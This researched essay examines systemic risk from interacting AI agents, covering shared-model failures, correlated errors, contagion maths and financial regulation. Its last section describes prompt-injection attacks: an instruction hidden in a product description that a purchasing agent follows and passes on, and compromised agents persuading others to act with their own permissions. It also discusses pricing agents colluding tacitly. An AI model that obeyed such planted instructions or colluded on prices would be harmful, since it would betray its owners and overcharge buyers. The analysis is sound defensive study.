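# Systemic risk from interacting AI agents, and whether regulation should target their interactions

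## What systemic risk means when the actors are AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as payments, trades or code changes, with limited human approval. Companies now use agents in shopping, banking, software and customer service, where the agents deal with one another as well as with people. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, such as payments or a power grid, stops working, rather than just one part of it. Economists and bank regulators developed the idea for finance. Researchers have more recently applied it to AI, arguing that many agents, each working as its owner intended, could together cause a system everyone relies on to fail. Support for that argument comes from experiments with agents that run on language models, the record of older automated systems such as trading programs, and theory. These sources of support vary considerably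 in strength.

### One purchase and the companies behind it

Suppose someone's washing machine breaks, and they tell a purchasing agent to find a replacement for under £450. The agent compares shops. At one of them, a pricing agent resets the price of every appliance several times an hour, based on rivals' prices and remaining warehouse stock. The two agents settle on £430 and a delivery date. A payment agent run by a payments company then checks the order for fraud and moves the money. No person approves the individual steps. Most of this is already feasible. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, noted in October 2026 that agents can search across products, manage payments and transact with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

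The household, the shop and the payments company are *deployers* because each puts an agent to work and sets its goal and permissions. Other companies, called *AI developers*, train the *foundation models* that these agents run on. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that can serve as the base for many different agents. Suppose the purchasing agent and the pricing agent run on one developer's model, the payment agent runs on another developer's model, and both developers rent computing power from the same cloud company.

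Interactions occur at three layers. In the first, AI developers deal with their suppliers of chips, computing power and finance. In the second, deployed agents exchange offers and instructions, or just track one another's prices. The third consists of the transactions themselves, such as the £430 payment and the order that the shop must now fulfil. A transaction turns a message between programs into an obligation on a person or a firm. Transactions also link the other two layers, since deployers pay developers to use their models and developers pay the cloud company out of that income.

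Suppose the developer behind the two shopping agents ships an update that makes its model unreliable with dates. Thousands of households and shops get wrong deliveries on the same morning, though most of them have never dealt with each other. This is an example of *common exposure*, where many agents or firms depend on the same model, supplier or data, so one fault hits them together. A fault can also spread from one agent or firm to others through the links between them, which is called *contagion*. For example, the pricing agent passes on a wrong stock figure, the purchasing agent places an order based on it, and the payment agent pays for goods that do not exist.

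Trouble can start even when no agent malfunctions. For example, the pricing agents of five shops may each raise their prices whenever a rival does. Purchasing agents then hurry to buy before the next rise, stocks fall, and the pricing agents raise prices again. This is a *feedback loop*, in which agents react to conditions that their own earlier reactions changed. The five pricing agents may instead learn that rivals match every price cut within minutes, and stop cutting. Prices then stay as high as a cartel would set them, without any agreement, which economists call *tacit collusion*.

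The household chose to use an agent, but a neighbour who buys a washing machine over the telephone pays the higher price too, and if the payments company has to shut down for a day, a café that had no part in the purchase cannot take cards. Costs that fall on people outside a deal are *externalities*, and they are the usual economic reason for regulating a deal that both sides wanted. Consumer law protects the household. The payments company and the cloud company are *sophisticated parties*, large, expert firms that the law presumes can protect their own interests, so it mostly leaves them to their contracts. *Interaction-based regulation* would regulate the dealings between agents or firms, rather than a model, a company or a use. One possible instrument is a *circuit breaker*, a rule that automatically pauses or slows activity when it crosses a set threshold. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden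 signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reported in June 2026 that the Bank was considering one that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

### What economists mean by it, and what EU law means

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) traces the term "systemic risk" to finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. In 2009 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board described it somewhat more broadly to the G20 governments, as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy.

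This wording requires harm to a financial service, such as payments, credit or insurance, but does not specify what kind of event damages the system behind it. A bank run, a software fault or a thousand agents selling the same bond would each count if it disrupted the service badly enough. The harm must also reach beyond finance, so a crash that ruins only the traders who took part does not qualify.

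The same test applies to other systems, but Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin caution that the risk depends on the domain. An attack on a power network can cause a blackout almost at once, whereas a gas network would still have gas in its pipes after a similar attack. A claim that agents pose a "systemic risk" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the system and the service.

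Article 3(65) of the European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain. The resulting legal duties fall on the developers of such models.

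The two definitions overlap only partly. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen fits Article 3(65) well, yet an economist might simply call it a dangerous product, since the harm can occur without any network failing. Conversely, if payment agents on small, cheap models jammed a national payment system, the economist would see a clear case of systemic risk, but Article 3(65) would not apply, because none of the models has high-impact capabilities. The article does refer to spread across the value chain, but that chain runs from developer to deployer to user. Contagion between the household's agent and the shop's agent passes between parties that do not supply each other with AI. One could perhaps stretch the article to cover agents that interact badly because they share one very capable model, but it is hard to see how it would cover agents that run on many modest ones.

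*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's earlier law on online platforms, and argues that the DSA identifies systemic risk better. The paper criticises EU legislation for sometimes reducing the source of the risk to specific capabilities of frontier models and sometimes attributing it to harms in economic markets. The DSA's text partly explains the paper's preference, because it requires very large platforms to look for systemic risks in the design, functioning and use of their services, including their algorithms, and so to examine the system as people use it. This requirement still doesn't cover agents that interact outside large platforms, and the paper lists multi-agent interactions among the risks that both laws overlook, along with discrimination at scale and large-scale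 hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Their own framework has four levels: single-model, multi-model, model-platform and model-institution. In the washing-machine example, a purchasing agent that invents a guarantee would fall under the single-model level, and the price spiral between shops would fall under the multi-model level. The model-platform level would cover a marketplace whose ranking algorithm steers all the purchasing agents to one seller, and the model-institution level would cover a bank that makes the payment agent part of its clearing process.

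This breadth is a drawback, because if every widespread harm is systemic, the word no longer distinguishes one kind of widespread harm from another. The working definition of Darius and colleagues has the same problem. It includes possible serious damage to "social values, assets or goods" and so extends to slow processes such as polarisation on social media. The economists' sense is more useful for deciding whether to regulate interactions between agents, because it provides a test (can people still get the service?) and does not assume a particular cause.

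### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

Bank regulators already distinguish between *microprudential* rules, which concern the soundness of each institution, and *macroprudential* rules, which concern the stability of the whole system. A small calculation shows why microprudential rules can fall short.

Suppose ten funds each hold £100 million of the same government bond, funded by £90 million of debt and £10 million of their own money. A rule limits each fund's assets to ten times its own money. If the bond loses 2% of its value, each fund has £98 million of assets and £8 million of its own money, a ratio of more than twelve. To get back to ten, it must sell £18 million of bonds and repay debt. This is prudent for a single fund, and if only one sold in a large market, the price would barely move. But all ten must sell, for a total of £180 million, nearly a fifth of their holdings.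 If those sales push the price down again, the funds must sell more, even though each has followed the rule throughout.

A milder version of this occurred in 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites market intelligence that hedge funds cutting their borrowing contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, though with limited spillover to other markets.

AI agents could behave like the ten funds without sharing a rule, because agents on the same model will tend to make similar decisions from similar inputs. In June 2026, CNA reported that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had said that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in stress. By November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, was also looking at direct dealings between agents.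 Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes an assessment of how markets could behave when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions.

Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the same committee, is less inclined to see something new. In a November 2026 speech, which Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises, he argued that people have always delegated decisions and have always risked the delegate pursuing something other than what they wanted. He stressed governance, transparency and accountability and did not advocate new regulation. Hall's point about delegation is sound, but it does not cover the case of the ten funds, where every manager did exactly what the investors asked.

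Interaction does not always end badly. Darius and colleagues borrow a rule of thumb from Fromm's earlier typology of *emergent* behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole that nobody could deduce from its individual components. When components and the system influence each other, a mix of reinforcing and inhibiting signals usually leads to an equilibrium. If there are only reinforcing signals, the process can run out of control, as in a nuclear chain reaction. In the bond market, the inhibiting signal comes from buyers who step in when the price looks low, and it weakens if these potential buyers run the same strategy as the sellers. The typology cannot be used to predict how often real agents will end up in a loop without inhibiting signals.

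*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai et al., 2025) extends the argument to language models that take one another's output as input. It defines an emergent systemic risk as a collective property that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, cannot be observed in single-model evaluations, and reduces the system's safety, reliability or accountability. If such properties are common, a developer could test every model carefully and still learn little about what the models do together. The paper is conceptual and leaves experiments to future work, but it cites market simulations in which separately aligned agents arrived at prices above the competitive level.

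Its first condition, that the risk be emergent, is also too strict for a general definition of systemic risk. When many firms run on the same model, their common exposure to a flaw in it may stop a payment system, even if the flaw is visible when someone tests that model alone.

Two taxonomies offer a preliminary classification of the possible failures. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and Bisconti and colleagues use this scheme as one of their starting points. The purchasing agent and the pricing agent miscoordinate if each waits for the other's confirmation and the order lapses, although both sides wanted the sale. They are in conflict if their aims clash and the contest does damage. Pricing agents collude if they cooperate at the buyers' expense.

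Darius and colleagues regard that work as the closest to their own. They generalise many of its risks, add others such as those that arise when an agent exits, and concentrate on consequences for society. They distinguish the unintended behaviour of a group of agents itself, which is usually a technical failure, from behaviour that affects the systems around the group, which is the systemic part. They draw on the literature and on two scenarios they wrote, one about a smart power grid, to derive patterns such as herding and tacit collusion. Such scenarios show that a failure is conceivable under stated assumptions, but not how likely it is.

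### How far agents already act alone

Likelihood depends in part on how much firms let agents do, and the most detailed recent figures come from British finance. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026, draws on responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), only the full survey, which 105 firms completed, included detailed questions about agents. The results describe those firms, not the whole sector. Firms could report more than one kind of agent, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The numbers of firms are calculated from the percentages.

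| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms | Firms, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

A further 14% planned to introduce agents within a year. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types, and 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers. No more than 9% of firms, about nine, used agents or planned to use them within a year for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Payment agents like the one in the washing-machine example are therefore still rare among these firms.

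Survey figures for firms "using" AI agents can include firms that are only experimenting with them. CNA cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI. The law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* appears to cite the same survey, but describes over half of firms as experimenting with agents and around 21% as past the pilot stage.

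The low figures for autonomy are only partly reassuring. An agent does not need broad autonomy to take part in a feedback loop. The ten funds above needed only a rule and a falling price, and nearly half of the surveyed firms have agents that execute actions within rules. A count of firms also doesn't measure how much money or how many transactions pass through the agents. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material, so a change of policy at a few large institutions could matter more than the percentages suggest.

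The sample also excludes the household's purchasing agent, because it consists of financial firms. On 30 October 2026, according to Legal 500, the FCA and three other British authorities issued a joint statement on personal agents that buy things and communicate with businesses for their users. Breeden said in June that, in trading, firms were mostly keeping autonomous AI to lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly.

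## Shared models that fail together

The faulty model update in the washing-machine example was a case of common exposure. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026) lists common exposure among five sources of systemic risk in finance. It notes that the triggering event can be small, because the damage depends on how many institutions face it at once.

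A flaw in a model is present in every AI agent that runs on it, so exposure can build for months before the flaw does any harm. A misleading input can trigger an old flaw even if the model hasn't been updated. If a news agency wrongly reports that a bank has defaulted, and the model gives that agency too much weight, agents at hundreds of firms may read the report in the same minute and sell the same bonds. Using a second agent to check the first helps little if both run on the same model, because the second is likely to make the same mistake.

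As Cecchetti and colleagues explain, models tend to estimate extreme losses poorly because the past data they learn from contains few examples. If many institutions rely on similar estimates, they may revise them at the same moment and rush to sell.

### Why adding agents does not spread the risk

An insurer can cover thousands of houses against fire because houses in different towns rarely burn on the same night. The more houses it covers, the closer its average loss per house stays to the expected value. Pooling risk in this way works less well for AI agents the more their losses are correlated.

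Suppose there are N agents, each agent's loss has variance s², and any two losses have correlation r. The variance of the total loss is the sum of N variances, each equal to s², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to r·s². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average loss:

s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

If the losses are independent, r is zero and the variance is s²/N, which approaches zero as N grows. If r is positive, only the second term shrinks, so the variance can never fall below r·s², however many agents there are.

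If 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of days, independently of one another, about ten fail on a typical day, and the chance that half of them fail on the same day is less than one in 10⁷⁰⁰. Now suppose that on one day in 1,000 a shared fault makes each agent fail with probability 0.9. Each agent's average failure rate can still be 1%, provided that it fails on about 0.91% of the other days. Someone who watched a single agent for a few months would probably notice no difference. But on the day of the shared fault, about 900 of the 1,000 agents fail, or about 900,000 if there are a million. More than half the agents therefore fail together about once every 1,000 days.

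The correlation between any two agents in this example is only about 0.08. The table shows how this correlation affects the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the share of agents that fail on a given day.

| Number of agents | Independent failures | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2.8 |

A payment system's risk of stopping depends on how often most of its agents fail at once, and the failure rate and correlation together don't determine that. Another 1,000 agents might each fail with probability 0.09 on one day in nine, and never on other days. Their failure rate would again be 1% and their correlation again 0.08, but there would be practically no chance of half of them failing on the same day.

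### The CrowdStrike update

A common shock of this kind occurred on 19 July 2024, though it involved no AI agents. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent customers a small configuration update for its Falcon software, which runs deep inside the Windows operating system. According to the company's analysis, the update relied on 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing field, Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

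CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. But CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Counting the affected machines would have badly understated the disruption, and counting affected agents could do the same.

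The customers did not need to be connected to one another for this to happen. A backup computer offered no protection if it ran the same software and received the same update. Mac and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows machines that were switched off during those 78 minutes. A crashed computer is easy to notice, but an AI agent with a faulty model may go on placing orders.

### Nagaraj and Lee's theorem

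The most developed mathematical version of the argument is in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph dated August 2026 by Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board. The views in it are their own.

The monograph begins with a single agent and adapts the formula that banks use for expected credit losses. An agent's expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, multiplied by its severity and by how far the agent's actions reach. The rest of the monograph concerns *fleets*, meaning populations of agents, and covers contagion, the limits of monitoring, deliberate attacks and an arms race between attackers and defenders. It concludes that operators can diversify away, detect or reverse much of the harm from individual agents, but only prevention reduces the irreversible harm that a whole fleet shares.

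The theorem on the common shock assumes that agent k causes harm

L_k = a_k·J + ξ_k

in each episode. J is the common shock, which has size M with probability p and is otherwise zero. The number a_k measures how strongly the agent depends on whatever the shock hits, and it averages 1 across a large fleet. The last term, ξ_k, is the agent's own bad luck. It has mean μ and finite variance, follows the same distribution for every agent, and is independent of the shock and of other agents' luck.

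Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by *expected shortfall*, the average harm in the worst share of episodes. If τ is 0.95, for example, that share is the worst 5%. As long as the shock is no more frequent than the worst share (p ≤ 1 − τ), the expected shortfall of the fleet's average harm approaches

M·p/(1 − τ) + μ

as the fleet grows. The ordinary expected harm is lower, at M·p + μ. The size of the fleet does not appear in the limit, so adding agents cannot remove the gap.

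In their illustration, the shock has size 1 and strikes in 3% of episodes, and μ is 0.15. Shock episodes then make up three-fifths of the worst 5% of episodes, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with an expected harm of 0.18. In their simulation, with fleets of up to 2,048 agents, the expected shortfall levelled off at 0.752. Without the shock, it fell towards the expected harm as the fleet grew.

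Nagaraj and Lee caution that all such numbers are illustrative. They chose plausible values without calibrating them to a real deployment or market, and they describe calibration as the central open problem. They also acknowledge that their theorem resembles standard models of loan portfolios, in which a recession hits all borrowers. If a shock is assumed to hit the whole fleet, a larger fleet unsurprisingly does not help. The difficult questions are how often such shocks occur and how many agents depend on the same thing.

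The second question matters a lot even within their model. If half the fleet ran on an AI model that the fault did not affect, a_k would average 0.5, and the expected shortfall in their illustration would fall from 0.75 to 0.45. The CrowdStrike update fits the same scheme, with a_k equal to zero for Macs, which the update did not affect. Nagaraj and Lee treat an accidental bad update as a common shock whose timing does not depend on the fleet.

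A deliberate attack is different because the attacker chooses the target. If attackers gain more from breaking a model that more agents use, and the model is no harder to break, they will put more effort into attacking it, so a larger fleet carries more risk. The same analysis also finds that operators whose agents can infect one another spend too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to others. This generalizes the externality in the washing-machine example.

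### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The obvious remedy is to spread agents across models from several developers. It works only if those models fail at different times.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers that more than 350 models gave to multiple-choice questions. The answers came from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 12.7% for random choice.

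Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. If that pattern continues, anyone who relies on diversity among models will have less of it as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of that difference would remain if the firms used 20 excellent recruiters instead, since they would also tend to reject the same weak applicants.

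Later work has found a similar pattern in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from research published in 2014, so those forecasters answered different questions. Possible leaks of answers into training data do not explain the result, because the average correlation was much the same on the 414 questions that passed a check for leaks.

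Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all the models fail at once, as the two groups of 1,000 agents above illustrated. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed together 5.2% of the time, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%.

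The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. The 5.2% rests on just 17 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, who re-marked the answers after finding that his first automatic marking misjudged wordy models.

The strongest challenge to these measurements comes from researchers who helped start the debate, including Nikhil Garg, a co-author of the paper by Kim and colleagues. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards used in that paper. They argue that models can fail together simply because some questions are hard, just as two unrelated students will both do badly on the hardest exam questions without copying. When they estimated the difficulty of each question and allowed for it, most of the excess correlation between models shrank, and some of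 it turned slightly negative.

They do not conclude that the models are independent, because they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, which makes a mistake that nearly all models share look like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found hardly any excess correlation, although those models probably have much in common. The excess correlation emerged only when they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

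The cause of a joint failure matters less for systemic risk than this dispute might suggest. If every payment agent misreads the same unusual instruction, payments stop whether the instruction was hard or the models had learned the same error. The cause does affect the remedy, because switching to another developer's model helps with a learned error but not with an instruction that is too hard for every available model.

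Some models appear less likely to fail together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini also performed best, contrary to the finding that better models make more similar errors. But 62 tasks provide weak evidence for a general rule.

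Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to find such pairs in advance. They collected answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and compressed the texts in pairs. Two texts that compress much better together than separately share patterns of wording and structure. They then checked how often the same models gave matching wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where zero is chance agreement and one is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Similarity of meaning, the more common measure, made almost no difference on its own. Choosing models that differ in wording and structure therefore seems to reduce shared failure without eliminating it.

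All this evidence concerns answers to test questions. It is relevant to misleading inputs, which may fool models from several developers at once, but much less so to broken updates, because a developer that ships one normally damages only its own models.

### One good model or several weaker ones

Critics of *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, have long compared it to a field with a single crop that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gave the modern argument its formal basis and showed that harm can arise even without a comparable shock. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own judgement or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes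 the next name on a list that may contain mistakes. If it used its own judgement instead, it would assess the remaining candidates afresh.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, under two assumptions about ranking errors, that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that two firms will both rationally adopt, even though both would do better on average if neither did. This does not hold for every more accurate algorithm, because a nearly perfect one would beat human judgement for both firms. The result concerns the average quality of decisions, so it does not show that a shared algorithm can cause a system to fail.

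Others doubt that the harm is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much overall welfare a hiring market can lose in this way and concludes that the danger does not appear grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the comparison with farming proves little by itself, and doubts that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that some applicants will be rejected everywhere. Both papers focus mainly on hiring, where a bad decision about one applicant does not stop the next firm from hiring. In payments, one failure is more likely to cause others.

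A more practical objection is that one well-tested model may fail less often than several weaker ones. Suppose a well-tested model has a fault that affects all its agents on one day in 1,000. Five weaker models each serve a fifth of the agents, and each has such a fault on one day in 200. Any individual user is better off with the well-tested model. But with the weaker models, most agents fail together only if at least three models fail on the same day. If their faults are independent, this happens about once in 800,000 days.

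That advantage shrinks quickly if the models share faults. If a tenth of each cheaper model's faults affect all five models at once, nearly all agents fail together about once in 2,000 days, half as often as with the single model. If a fifth do, the advantage disappears, and users have put up with more frequent faults for nothing. The choice between one model and several therefore depends on how much their serious faults overlap, which nobody has measured in deployed agents.

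Diversity does not always require less accurate models, however. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research which found that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A bank could, in principle, choose among them without losing accuracy.

Agents that share a model may still differ because deployers give them different instructions, data and tools. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues on theoretical grounds that the effect on the financial system depends on how agents' designs vary across institutions and how closely they are linked, as well as on the models themselves. A purchasing agent that checks delivery dates against a shop's calendar would still work if its model got dates wrong, but no instruction would keep it working if the model stopped responding.

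Experiments suggest that this variety is hard to create. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the prompt and the randomness of the output did not fix the lack of variety in code written by a single model. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, had people and language models play games that sometimes rewarded players for choosing differently. The models started out very similar and adjusted to the rewards, but they were worse than people at sustaining different choices. Deployers who copy a popular prompt may also copy the errors it causes. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when it drew each answer independently. A link appeared when all the questions in a run shared worked examples in the prompt or a random seed,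 the number that fixes a model's random choices.

Agents' environment may do more than their instructions to make them behave differently from one another. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), agents strongly agreed on the first day, but prices, capacity and ratings then responded to their choices. Whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models. A carrier that everyone chooses fills up, so some shippers have to go elsewhere. Nothing similar limits how many agents misread the same date or fail in the same model outage.

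Agents' surroundings can also make them act alike. Nagaraj and Lee prove that a fleet can acquire a common risk even when every agent runs on a different model, if the agents copy one another more when conditions are bad. They call this increase in copying a conjecture, because no experiment has yet tested it in AI agents under stress. If it is correct, requiring every firm to use a different model would still leave some of the common risk.

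## Faults that spread from agent to agent

Agents could pass faults to one another even if every firm used a different model. A fault can spread whenever one agent acts on what another sends it, as when the purchasing agent relied on the pricing agent's wrong stock figure. An attacker could also hide an instruction in a product description, and a purchasing agent could follow it and copy it into its message to the payment agent. Or the payments company might fail to pay the shop, leaving the shop unable to pay its supplier.

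### When a fault takes off

Suppose each affected agent reaches k others on average and affects each of them with probability p. The first agent then affects kp others on average, those affect (kp)² more, and so on. If kp is below 1, the fault dies out after affecting an average of

1 + kp + (kp)² + … = 1/(1 − kp)

agents, including the first. If kp is above 1, the fault can take off. In a large network with random links, the share S of agents that it then reaches satisfies

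S = 1 − e^(−kpS)

The right-hand side is the probability that at least one affected neighbour passes the fault on.

| Links per agent (k) | Probability per link (p) | kp | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.8 | Dies out after about 5 agents |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.2 | Can reach 31% of the network |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.6 | Dies out after 2 or 3 agents |
| 8 | 0.30 | 2.4 | Can reach 88% of the network |
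| 4 | 0.30 | 1.2 | Can reach 31% of the network |

Halving the number of links therefore prevents large outbreaks when p is 0.15, but only makes them smaller when p is 0.30.

Many incidents stay small even above the threshold. When kp is 1.2, a fault that starts at a random agent spreads widely only about 31% of the time. Otherwise it affects about six agents on average, much like a fault in the first row of the table. An operator who had seen only a few incidents could easily conclude that the network was safe.

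Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this rule for fleets of agents. They use percolation theory, which treats each link between agents as open with probability p and closed otherwise. A fault spreads to every agent connected to the first faulty agent by a path of open links. In their simulations with 4,000 agents, the size of large outbreaks closely matched the formula.

They also calculate how much segmentation, or dividing a fleet into isolated groups, limits an outbreak. When kp is 2 within each group, an outbreak can reach 80% of an undivided fleet, but only 20% of a fleet in four groups and 5% of a fleet in sixteen. These reductions hold only if the fault starts in one group. An attacker who can get into every group can cause as much damage as in an undivided fleet, and a faulty update to a shared model reaches every group at once.

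Links are rarely spread evenly in real networks. Suppose 90% of agents have 4 links and 10% have 44, so the average is still 8. Links lead disproportionately to the well-connected agents, so an agent at the end of a random link has 26 links on average. A fault arrives through one of these and can spread through the other 25. If the probability p that it passes along a link is 0.1, each newly affected agent affects 2.5 others on average, and the fault can spread widely. A calculation based on the average of 8 links would give only 0.8.

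How strongly faults spread also depends on what the agents do. Nagaraj and Lee expect contagion to be mild among medical triage assistants, which do not directly compromise one another. Software agents that share passwords and code are more exposed.

### How links absorb or spread a loss

Economists who study banks have found that links can protect a network as well as endanger it, whereas the threshold rule treats every link as a danger. Suppose a payments company collapses, and 20 other firms each have £2 million of their own money to absorb losses. A firm that loses more than this also fails and passes the rest of the loss to its creditors. The table shows how many of the 20 fail under three arrangements.

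| Who bears the loss | Loss of £11 million | Loss of £50 million |
|---|---|---|
| One creditor, then that firm's only creditor, and so on | 5 | 20 |
| Four creditors that deal only with one another | 4 | 4 |
| All 20 firms equally | 0 | 20 |

If all 20 firms share the £11 million, each loses £550,000 and survives. If they share the £50 million, each loses £2.5 million and fails. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) proved a general result of this kind in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*. Dense links between banks make a system more stable when shocks are small, but more fragile than a weakly connected one when shocks exceed a certain size.

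But isolation leaves outsiders with more of the loss. In the second arrangement, the four firms absorb only £8 million of the £50 million, and customers or other outside creditors bear the remaining £42 million. If all 20 firms share the loss, outsiders bear £10 million.

Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, explain why cascades in well-connected networks can be rare but widespread. Suppose a firm has lent £20 million in equal parts and has £5 million of its own money. If it has two borrowers, the default of either can ruin it. If it has ten, it can survive two defaults but not three. More links therefore make one failure less likely to cause another. But once several firms have failed, a well-connected firm is likely to have lent to more than one of them. Gai and Kapadia also find that similar shocks can have very different effects depending on where they hit, so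 how well a network survived past shocks is a poor guide to its resilience.

These results apply directly to the failed payment in the opening example, but less well to the wrong stock figure. Ten creditors can share a loss, but a wrong figure is just as wrong however many agents receive it. Extra links help against errors only if agents use them to compare sources. Bisconti and colleagues write that, in general, dense links speed up both coordination and contagion, while sparse links limit the spread of a fault but make it harder for the group to correct.

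### Agents that persuade other agents

So far, faults have been modelled as spreading along each link with some fixed probability. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish two ways an attack can pass from one agent to another. The first is technical, such as a stolen password that works on both agents. The second is persuasion, in which a compromised agent sends a request that looks authorised and the receiver carries it out with its own legitimate permissions, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the receiver.

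Let k₁ and p₁ describe the technical links, and k₂ and p₂ the links through which agents can send each other requests. An attack can take off if

k₁p₁ + k₂p₂ > 1

In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, the technical links alone give a reproduction number of 0.8, which is safe because it is below 1. Persuasion adds 0.4, for a total of 1.2, so an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. If persuasion adds 0.8 instead, an outbreak can reach 64%. A security team that checked only the technical links would have approved both fleets.

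Adding the two parts is justified only if a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical attack. If it can only repeat the request, a large outbreak requires one of the parts to exceed 1 by itself, and would not occur in either example. Nagaraj and Lee think persuaded agents will usually spread both in a shared workspace, where the harmful action is often writing something that other agents read, but they do not test this.

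Isolating networks and protecting passwords reduces technical spread, but agents in separate parts of the technical network may still be able to message each other. If spread through persuasion alone exceeds the threshold, dividing only the technical network does not limit the outbreak. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that agents should be able to tell their owner's instructions from another agent's text, and that a request should not carry the permissions of the person the sender works for. Operators can also restrict which agents may contact one another.

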